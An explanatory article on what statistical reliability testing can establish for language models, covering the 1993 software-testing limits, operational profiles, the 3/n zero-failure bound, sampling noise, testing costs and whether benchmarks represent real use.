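# How much reliability testing can establish for language models

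## The 1993 finding on software testing, and how language models differ

Reliability testing means running a system under conditions like those of real use and estimating from its failure rate how often it will fail in future. Engineers have long tested mechanical and electronic parts this way, and researchers have tried to do the same for software since the early 1970s. Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, are a recent and difficult case. Companies use them to answer customers, summarise documents and write code, and the people responsible want to be able to say how rarely the models fail.

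Two papers from 1993 set a limit on how much reliability testing alone can establish. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated that testing such software to the required standard would take many human lifetimes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Both calculations rest on assumptions about how a system receives its inputs and how fast it can be tested. Language models depart from those assumptions, which sometimes helps the tester and sometimes doesn't.

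### Why a program has a failure rate

Software does not fail from wear, as metal parts do. Butler and Finelli concede that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, so in one sense its reliability is meaningless. Its failures still involve chance because users, sensors and other machines send it inputs that nobody can predict in detail, and a faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that it handles wrongly.

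Engineers often call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from the "random" failures of hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction very misleading. The fault is systematic because a program that fails on an input will keep failing on it until someone repairs the program. But what matters to people who rely on the program is when such an input will next occur, and nobody knows that.

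In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) represent every possible input to a program as a point in a space. Each point either always gives an acceptable output or never does. The tester doesn't know which points fail or which inputs will come up next in use, and needs probability to express both uncertainties. For example, suppose a payroll program miscalculates the pension of anyone born on 29 February. The fault isn't random, but how often it causes an error depends on the firm's staff. It affects roughly one calculation in 1,461 at a large firm with ordinary staff, and none at a firm where nobody was born on that date.

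The *operational profile* of a system is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions it meets in real use. Its *failure rate* is the probability that one use (a reply, a task or an hour of running, as stated) ends in a failure of a stated kind. If P(x) is the probability that the profile gives to input x, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it does not, then the failure rate is

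p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

with the sum running over all inputs. The profile is half of the formula, so a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular use and never to the program alone. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten would see it fail about 13% of the time. Reverse the mix and the figure is about 41%, with the same model.

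The formula also explains why a count of bugs is a poor guide to reliability. In IBM data that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults in nine large products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred of those does less for users than repairing one fault that causes a failure every few years. Two activities that are both called testing therefore need separate names. *Representative testing* uses inputs drawn from the operational profile to estimate or bound the failure rate. *Fault-finding testing* uses inputs that look likely to cause trouble, so that developers can find faults and fix them. In both, someone or something must judge whether each output is a failure. Software engineers call this judge the *oracle*; for language models it is usually called the *grader*.

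No finite number of tests reveals p exactly, but a tester can use the results to compute an *upper bound at 95% confidence*. The procedure for computing this bound, if used repeatedly, gives a figure below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular system is as good as the bound. Calculating that probability would require assumptions about the system made before the tests. Zhao gives an example of a claim with all the necessary parts, for a customer-support model. An assessor would accept a named version, for one billing-dispute conversation with a described population of customers, only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%.

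### A million years of testing

The most familiar target in this field is civil aviation's requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that this target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board. Failure rates below about one per ten million hours count as *ultra-high reliability*.

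Butler and Finelli work through a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a 10-hour mission. They suppose that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and for a system that receives K inputs an hour this comes very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt) after t hours. Waiting times of this kind have a single parameter, the mean time to failure. Setting the chance of failure in 10 hours to one in a billion gives

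mean time to failure = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If a tester runs n copies at once and replaces each one that fails, the expected wait for r failures is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. With one copy, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With ten copies it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Such systems were so expensive that their makers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

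Even these figures understate the testing needed, because a single failure is weak evidence. Suppose the tester wants no more than a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target. If the test ends at the first failure, a system ten times worse than the target will pass more than half the time. Reducing the chance of passing such a system to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test that ends with no failures must run for a similar order of time. Assuming a constant p also makes the task easier, because if the probability of failure changed during a mission, the tester would have to estimate it separately for each moment. Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts, extrapolating from the trend of repairs and taking a vote among several separately written programs, and find that each still requires an impossible amount of testing.

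### What a clean record is worth

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had submitted their paper in 1990, two years before the NASA paper. They ask what an observer may believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Their method is Bayesian, which means that the observer starts with some degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer who begins with no preference among failure rates, Littlewood and Strigini derive the chance that the program survives a further time t:

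chance of survival = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the system a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and a 0.1% chance of another 999,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the system would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

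Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume an observer who knows nothing about a program before testing it, since the team and its methods have a history. They therefore also work backwards, calculating what an observer must have believed beforehand to give a program even odds of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put the chance of survival at 46%, and in another at 49.9%. The test added about four percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so almost all of the observer's confidence came from before the test.

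The question is then where such prior belief could come from. The paper considers good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and finds that together they justify somewhat stronger claims but leave a gap of several orders of magnitude. Neither paper denies that engineers can build software this reliable. Littlewood stresses the difference between the reliability a system achieves and the reliability anyone can show before it goes into use. Some systems have proved extremely reliable, but their owners learned this only after long service.

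### The exception for slow systems

The NASA paper contains its own exception. Let R be the time that one test takes, K the rate at which inputs arrive in real use, and P the permitted chance of failure in a mission of length t. The expected wait for one failure, if the system only just meets its target, is then about

test time = R · K · t / P.

A small K helps because the target applies to hours of service, and a system that handles few inputs in those hours has fewer chances to fail. The tester can also run the inputs one after another, without the pauses that separate them in service. Butler and Finelli list the results for the same target in a table, with each test taking a tenth of a second. The number of tests in the middle column follows from their formula.

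| Inputs in real use | Tests expected before one failure | Test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 360 trillion | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 36 trillion | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 600 billion | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 10 billion | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 417 million | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 14 million | 16 days |

The million years therefore come from combining a severe target with a high input rate, not from software as such. Butler and Finelli give the exception little weight, for reasons that are also relevant to language models. The application, not the tester, determines the input rate, and a flight controller needs about ten readings a second. Systems with infrequent inputs usually do more computing on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. Someone must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes far longer than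 producing it.

Safety equipment that acts only on demand fits the exception well. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, is needed only when something else has gone wrong. Its requirement was a probability of failure per demand, and testers could simulate demands in quick succession. Littlewood reports a test there of about 46,000 demands. If none fails, that is enough to support a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 per demand at 99% confidence.

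In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) corrected a common reading of their earlier work, which had set no fixed limit on the reliability that can be claimed. Other authors had credited it with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit applies to a claim together with the confidence one wants in it, and that it depends on the system, the evidence testers can collect about it and what engineers already know about systems of its type. It would be absurd to suppose that the same limit held for a few lines of reactor-protection code and for a national air traffic control network.

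They also reported that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated test campaigns feasible, so the number of tests was less often the obstacle. Doubts now centered on the equipment that feeds in the tests and the oracle that judges the results. Their earlier *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* gives the reason these doubts grow as the claimed failure rate gets lower. If a mismatch between test inputs and real ones shifts the estimated failure rate by one in 100,000, the error is only 1% of a claimed rate of one in a thousand. But it is ten times a claimed rate of one in a million, and running more tests does not reduce it.

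Modest testing can still be useful. The synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had a more than one in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a modest amount of realistic testing would have given high confidence that no such bug was present.

### What changes with a language model

A language model seems at first to resemble the slow system in the table. Its natural unit of use is a reply or a task, tests can follow one another without waiting for real time to pass, and the same model can run on as many machines as the tester will pay for. If 1,000 copies each produce a reply every ten seconds, they produce a million replies in under three hours and a billion in about 116 days. With enough money, a tester could run the NASA paper's test with 10,000 copies on a language model, although that test is purely theoretical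 for flight computers.

The speed helps more with a claim about one person's use than with a claim about a whole service. At a failure rate of one in a billion replies, a person who asks ten questions a day would almost certainly never see a failure, while a company that serves 100 million replies a day would see one about every ten days. K is very large for the company's service as a whole, so a promise that no user will meet a given failure this year is as hard to test as any reliability claim in aviation.

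Extra copies also add evidence only if each one is tested on inputs drawn independently from the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. The paper treats the tasks as independent and restricts its method to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. In a long conversation, or when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, an early mistake can alter everything that follows, so a thousand steps may give much less information than a thousand separate tests.

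A language model's inputs are harder to specify than sensor readings. A flight controller receives a known set of variables, and engineers can often simulate the physics that produces them. A language model accepts almost any text, and small changes that preserve the text's meaning can greatly affect performance. Zhao cites experiments in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats of the same prompts. The experiments don't show how often real users encounter the bad formats, but they do show that testers can't test one wording and assume the model will perform equally well on similar ones.

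Butler and Finelli could define a failure as a departure from the specification, but many requests to a language model have no specification. Whether a summary leaves out something important, or an email has the right tone, depends partly on who asked, and the people or models that grade the output disagree with one another and make mistakes. The 2011 concern about the oracle, which judges whether an output is correct, was a refinement for reactor software, but it applies to language models from the first test.

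Finally, some users want the model to fail. The sum that defines the failure rate takes the operational profile as given and assumes that inputs arrive for reasons unrelated to whether they cause failures. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and reuses them. If one prompt in a billion produces a forbidden output, ordinary users will seldom send it, but an attacker who has found it can send it all day. For this reason, Zhao treats security as a separate property that requires an explicit account of the attacker, as do Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

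### Two sources of chance

In the software of 1993, a given input either always succeeded or always failed. A language model, at each step, computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the system samples one. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer one time and a false one the next. Operators can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the system always takes the most likely fragment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even then, commercial services do not return identical answers every time.

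Chance thus enters twice, once when a prompt arrives and again when the model samples its output. In the formula for the failure rate, the 0 or 1 of F(x) gives way to a probability q(x), the chance that a single reply to prompt x is a failure:

p = Σ P(x) · q(x).

When the failure is a particular unwanted behaviour, q(x) is the *elicitation probability* of the prompt x. A developer who finds that a conventional program handles an input correctly doesn't need to test that input again, but one good reply from a language model is much weaker evidence. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always pass a single test, yet it will produce about 100 failures if users send it a million times.

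Very different models can have the same failure rate. One model might always fail on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, while another fails on every prompt with probability one in a thousand. A tester who picks a single prompt and samples it a million times will measure the second model's failure rate very well, but will almost certainly see no failures from the first and wrongly conclude that it never fails.

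Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, states the general rule. The total variance of a test result is the variance between questions, which Wang calls data noise, plus the average variance between repeated answers to one question, which he calls prediction noise. If a tester draws n prompts and samples each of them k times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · [variance of q(x) between prompts + (1/k) · average of q(x)(1 − q(x))].

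Raising k shrinks only the second term. Nothing but more prompts will shrink the first.

Which term is larger has to be measured. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was usually the larger term, so averaging over repeated answers made the comparisons much more precise. But the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out in a comparison, though not when the aim is to bound one model's failure rate.

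*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more from question to question. On problems about the validity of logical arguments, the pattern was reversed. NIST therefore separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the list represents. A failure rate in real use concerns that wider population, so its margin of error has to include the chance variation in which prompts the tester drew.

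A tester who only wants to bound the failure rate can handle both sources of chance by drawing a new prompt from the operational profile for every test and sampling one reply to it. Each test then fails with probability p, regardless of how much of p comes from bad prompts and how much from unlucky replies. The tests are also independent, so the 1993 arithmetic applies without change. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly is worthwhile when new prompts are expensive to obtain or when the tester needs to know which prompts are dangerous.

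## Setting a target failure rate and counting the tests it needs

The number of independent tests needed to support a claim depends mainly on the failure rate to be ruled out, so the tester must choose that rate before testing begins. A rate of "one in a million" means little until the tester has stated what counts as a failure, how much harm it does, and whether the million are replies, conversations or tasks.

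### Failures, severity and units

Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Some replies will be clumsy, some will give the wrong opening hours, and a few may state a dangerous dose. Dangerous doses need their own target, because a single failure rate for all these errors would give almost no information about them. The chain can calculate that target from the harm it will accept. If the model gives a million replies a year, one dangerous dose in 20 leads to an injury, and the chain will accept one injury in ten years, it can tolerate two dangerous doses a year, or two per million replies.

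Littlewood and Strigini derive requirements in the same way, from an analysis of the larger system that the computer serves. They also point out that the right unit for a failure rate depends on the system. Flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. A rate per demand suits an emergency shutdown system.

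The pharmacy can use a rate per demand too. If 2% of its customers' questions are about doses, and the model never gives a dose in its other replies, then a rate of two failures per million replies equals one per 10,000 dose questions. A tester who draws only dose questions needs a fiftieth as many tests.

Language models can also carry information from one reply to the next, which affects whether to count failures per reply, per conversation or per task. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) addresses the same problem in conventional programs. The usual statistics assume that a program's response depends only on its current input, which isn't true of a program with a memory. But if the program regularly returns to a fixed starting state, the tester can treat everything it receives between resets as a single input. A chatbot that begins each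 conversation afresh should therefore have a failure rate per conversation, and an agent that uses tools to complete a job should have one per job. A rate per reply is valid only if every reply starts from a blank session. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has no clean reset, so the tester must either switch off the memory or treat a user's whole history as one input.

### Converting between units

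At one failure per million replies, a service that gives a billion replies a day produces 1,000 failures a day. A person who receives ten replies a day has about a 0.36% chance of seeing a failure in a year. The two figures are consistent, because a hundred million such people receive a billion replies a day, and about 365,000 of them will see a failure within the year.

| Failures per reply | Chance that a person with 10 replies a day sees one in a year | Failures per day at a billion replies a day |
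|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.36% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 274,000 | 1 |

Long tasks multiply the opportunities for failure in a similar way. If a task has m steps, each step fails independently with probability s, and any failed step ruins the task, then the task fails with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ,

which is close to m · s when that product is small. An agent that fails on one step in 1,000 will therefore fail on 9.5% of 100-step tasks. To bring task failures down to one in 1,000, the developer must bring step failures down to about one in 100,000.

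Real agents can fail fewer or more tasks than this formula predicts. Failed steps often cluster in the same tasks, because a task that confuses the agent at one step is likely to confuse it at the next, so the same number of failed steps ruins fewer tasks. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. But the finished work can be wrong even when every step looks acceptable.

Testing steps one at a time would not save effort, even if the steps failed independently. The target failure rate for a step is 100 times stricter than for a task, so it takes 100 times as many tests, and 300,000 single steps are as much work as 3,000 tasks of 100 steps. Testing whole tasks gives the same information without assuming independence.

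### The zero-failure bound

The simplest result a test can give is a clean record. If the system fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent, then the chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass n tests without a failure less than one time in 20, which is why the bound has 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the threshold is one time in 100 and the bound becomes 4.6/n. The approximation is good even for short tests. After 100 clean tests, 3/n gives a bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%.

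The same rule gives the number of tests needed for a target failure rate. Bounding the rate at one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, and one in a million takes three million. Zhao's customer-support claim, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure, needs only 119 clean conversations. The pharmacy needs 1.5 million clean tests if it tests on all its customers' questions, or 30,000 if it tests on dose questions alone.

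Safety engineers already use this arithmetic. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, defines four "safety integrity levels". For equipment that acts on demand, the strictest level requires a failure probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, and 46,000 at 99%, about the size of the Sizewell B test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's own table, which lists ten times as many demands for the same level because its numbers correspond to the stricter end of the range, one in 100,000.

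Published bounds can also differ because researchers allocate the 5% risk differently. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to the chance that one fixed prompt produces harmful text. The interval allows half of the risk for its lower end and half for its upper end, so after n clean tests the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Someone who needs only an upper bound can allow the whole 5% for it and use 3/n, which needs almost a fifth fewer tests to reach the same bound.

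### What the bound assumes

The 3/n rule holds if the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, the grader makes no mistakes, and the system doesn't change between testing and use. If test questions are related, the grader misses failures, or the model is updated, the true failure rate can be higher than the calculated bound. Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, but a language model doesn't have to be if each test uses a freshly drawn prompt and a single sampled reply.

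Daniels and Tudor doubt that real software often satisfies such assumptions. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter exceeds its maximum of 65,535. The program passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next one. Just before that failure, the rule would have bounded its failure rate at about one in 22,000. They also describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure, then failed on 29 February 2020.

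The counter is less of a threat to a language model that begins every session from the same state. The date is still a concern because the facts users ask about change, and a model that gave correct answers about tax rules in March may give wrong ones in April. Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that any copy will run for two hours. Similarly, a million short conversations with a language model provide little evidence about long ones. This matters unless the tester has chosen the short conversation as the unit of testing and users keep to that length.

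### When a good model fails the test

A zero-failure test often rejects models that meet the target. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 and accepts the model only if all of them succeed. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses passes 5% of the time, as intended. But a model with a third of that failure rate still fails once in 3,000 tests on average, and it passes only 37% of the time. A model with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the target.

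The tester can reduce this waste by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. With x failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. When failures are rare, their number closely follows the Poisson distribution, so for a given x the bound is roughly a constant divided by n. The constant is 4.74 for one failure and 6.30 for two.

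| Failures allowed | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% | Chance of passing at 95%, model 3 times better than target | Chance of passing at 95%, model 10 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 4.61/n | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 6.64/n | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 8.41/n | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 13.1/n | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 20.1/n | 97% | over 99.9% |

For a target of one failure in 1,000 runs, a test that allows two failures needs 6,300 runs instead of 3,000, but a model ten times better than the target almost always passes it. If the developer expects the model to be only three times better, a fair test has to allow about ten failures and needs 17,000 runs. The closer a model's failure rate is to the target, the more runs it takes to tell the two apart.

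The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives a model that misses the target another chance to pass. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests, continues to 4,740 after one failure, and continues to 6,300 after two. A model with a failure rate exactly at the target would pass 7.6% of the time with one extension allowed and 9.4% with two, so the results would not justify a claim of 95% confidence. Statisticians have designed tests that allow repeated checks, but these need larger samples.

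Daniels and Tudor write that a tester must start again after any failure, because the mathematics requires a record without failures. This is too strict if the system is unchanged, since the table shows how to count its failures, but it is right if the developer fixes the fault, because the earlier tests were then on a different system. Discarding the failure while keeping the successes would also overstate the evidence for the new version, which may contain other faults of the same kind or new ones from the repair.

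Restarting the test after every repair creates a smaller problem: the model gets more chances to pass by luck. If the repairs achieve nothing, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the target still has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A report of a clean test should therefore mention how many earlier versions failed.

### The chance of no failures at all

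An upper bound on the failure rate does not directly tell an operator how likely the system is to get through a year without a single failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard this second quantity as the more practical one. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for survival time also works for counts of tests. After n uses without failure, an observer who began with no preference among failure rates should give the next N uses this chance of all succeeding:

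n / (n + N).

The derivation takes two steps. The observer starts by giving every failure rate p equal weight. A clean run of n tests has probability close to e^(−np) when p is small, so the weights shrink in that proportion, and rescaling them to add up to one gives n · e^(−np). The chance of N further successes at a known rate is e^(−Np), and averaging this over the weights gives

∫ n · e^(−np) · e^(−Np) dp = n / (n + N).

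After a million tests without a failure, the chance that the next billion uses all succeed is 1,000,000 / 1,001,000,000, or about 0.1%. The chance of seeing no failure stays at or above 95% for only about the next 52,600 uses. A service that sends a billion replies a day reaches that number in under five seconds. A single customer who receives 3,650 replies a year has a 99.6% chance of seeing no failure in that year.

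The 0.1% chance of no failures in a billion uses comes almost entirely from the possibility that the model is far more reliable than the test could show. The observer's average estimate of the failure rate is one in a million. A model with exactly that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, and its chance of never failing is e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. But the observer also assigns a probability of about 0.1% to failure rates below one in a billion, and a model with a rate that low could well complete a billion uses without failing.

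The same observer assigns a 95% probability to failure rates below 3/n. The Bayesian calculation and the earlier bound give the same number, although they use different ideas of probability. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. This is correct for an observer who starts with equal weights, but not in general.

Equal weights are only one way to express ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini chose them for a technical reason, because a more usual choice breaks down when a test shows no failures and leaves probabilities that do not add up to a finite total. Their general formula is

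((b + n) / (b + n + N))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the observer's beliefs before the test. Equal weights correspond to a = 1 and b = 0. Another standard choice for an observer without information sets a to one half, and the chance of a billion successes after a million clean tests then rises from 0.1% to 3.2%. The two answers differ by a factor of about 30, although neither would persuade anyone to promise a billion uses without failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid choosing a single starting belief by working with a whole set of them and reporting the range of results. Strong evidence from outside the test would change the answer much more.

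### What the tests cost

AI companies charge for text by the token, a fragment that is often shorter than a word. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens for its small model, GPT-6 Luna, if customers submitted requests in batches and could wait for the answers. Its top model, GPT-6 Astra, cost exactly 100 times as much. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, stored in November 2026, gives prices that work out the same as Luna's with the full batch discount.

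A short test with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.000175 on Luna and $0.0175 on Astra. It costs $0.028 without a discount on the largest model that Anthropic sells to the general public, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page prices at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Agent tasks cost far more, because the agent reads files, runs tools and reviews its own work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured a cost of $7.09 per coding task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. In tests by Microsoft (2026), one run of a code upgrade cost between $1.03 and $67.33, depending on the upgrade and the model.

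The table below multiplies these prices by the number of clean tests needed for a 95% bound. The token counts for the short query and the price of an expert red-team session are assumptions. In each session, a specialist spends four hours trying to make the model misbehave, at $125 an hour.

| Target failure rate | Clean tests | Short query, small model | Short query, top model | Agent coding task | Expert session (assumed $500) |
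|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $0.53 | $53 | $21,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5.25 | $525 | $213,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $525 | $52,500 | $21 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $525,000 | $52.5 million | $21 billion | $1.5 trillion |

For short queries, sampling is now cheap enough to test a claim that a model fails at most once in a million queries. A small company could afford the test on a small model, and a large company could afford it on a top model. Testing a claim of one in a billion on the small model would cost about half a million dollars. A large developer could afford that, but the test would also need three billion representative prompts and a grader that almost never makes a mistake. The table excludes the cost of grading. A person who spent one minute on each of three million replies would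 need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The estimate for top models also assumes that they answer briefly. On the broad set of tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task at its highest setting. Its cost per task ranged from $0.82 at the lowest effort to $3.26 at the highest. At $0.82 each, three million tests would cost about $2.5 million.

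For agent tasks, testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 is affordable, and testing for one in 10,000 is possible for a well-funded developer. Testing for one in a million would cost $21 million for one version of one agent, and another $21 million if the developer changed the agent and had to restart. It would also take a long time. OpenAI reported that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. At that speed, the three million tasks needed would take 228 years in sequence, or 83 days with 1,000 copies running at once.

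Expert sessions take too long to meet any of these targets except perhaps the first. Three million four-hour sessions would take about 6,000 years of full-time work. Experts who search for failures also behave differently from ordinary users. If their sessions found no failures, the result would put an upper bound on the chance that a similar expert finds one in another session, but it would not give the failure rate in everyday use.

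Prices for short queries have fallen quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the small model in the table, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At full price, three million of the short queries assumed here would have cost about $12,000 before the cut and $2,400 after it. By late September they cost $1,050 on GPT-6 Luna. Since the bound is 3/n, a tenfold fall in price lets the same budget buy ten times as many tests and so lower the bound tenfold. Prices for top models have not fallen in the same way. Astra's price per token was two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model, and although Astra used far fewer tokens, its coding tasks still cost about 15% more.

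### How large published evaluations are

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, one of the larger recent studies, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in nine school math word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They collected 16 to 40 answers to every version, depending on the model, or 1.6 to 4 million answers per model for each problem. On one problem, when a majority vote among 16 attempts decided the final answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed about 0.025% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark would have scored both models at nearly 100%.

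Kim and colleagues wanted to measure failure rates, which takes many more tests than bounding them. They calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million samples. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples, provided none of them fails. The study left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to estimate a rate, but those are the cases where a zero-failure bound is most useful. If a model answered 100,000 independently drawn versions of a problem without an error, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate on that problem was below three in 100,000.

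Evaluations of agents are thousands of times smaller. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)*, a page on a Princeton University site that tracks agent performance, lists the total cost of running that model through each of several complete benchmarks. The totals range from $2.66 to $232.36, and the largest would buy about 33 coding tasks at the 2026 price for Astra. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combines sets of 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and each agent attempts every task three times, for a total of 966 runs. That is about 2% of the number of simulated demands at Sizewell B.

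A few hundred tasks are enough to rank agents that still fail often. In September 2026 the two leading agents tied at 62 out of 100 on an earlier version of the index, which was enough to show that they made mistakes. That many tasks would be too few to support a strong claim about a nearly perfect agent. The three attempts at each task are not independent draws from the range of possible tasks, so the cautious sample size is 322 tasks rather than 966 runs. If an agent completed all 322 without error, and they were a random sample of the work it would do in practice, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 0.9%.

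## Drawing test inputs that represent real use

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate for the population of inputs the tester sampled. The bound applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample of real use, or if the tester has an argument that connects the tests to real use. Engineers can build such a sample for a reactor's shutdown system from the physics of the plant, but someone testing a language model has to find out what people type into it.

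### Scores, failure counts and failure rates

Zhao compares the two purposes of testing to driving lessons and the driving test. In lessons, an instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres to correct weaknesses. In the test, an examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving and decides whether the learner passes. The number of mistakes in the lessons is a poor guide to how often the driver will make mistakes next year, because the instructor chose the manoeuvres for their difficulty.

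A count of failures from red-teaming has the same defect. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the previous section hires specialists, who get 40 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts. The chain can use those answers to repair the service, but it can't take 4% as the service's failure rate. The true rate could be thousands of times lower if the specialists used questions that almost no customer asks, or higher than 4% if all 40 answers came from one common question in its usual wording.

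Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Their designers favour hard questions, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them. Zhao accepts that a benchmark result can support a claim about reliability, but only if the tester has defined failure, justified the link between the questions and the operational profile, and calculated the statistical uncertainty.

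A clean benchmark result doesn't by itself show that a model is reliable in real use either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an extreme case in which a model fails on every input of one kind, and that kind is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up almost all of real use. The model will probably pass the benchmark without a failure and then fail nearly every user. Unless the tester assumes something about how the two populations of inputs are related, zero failures on the benchmark put no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

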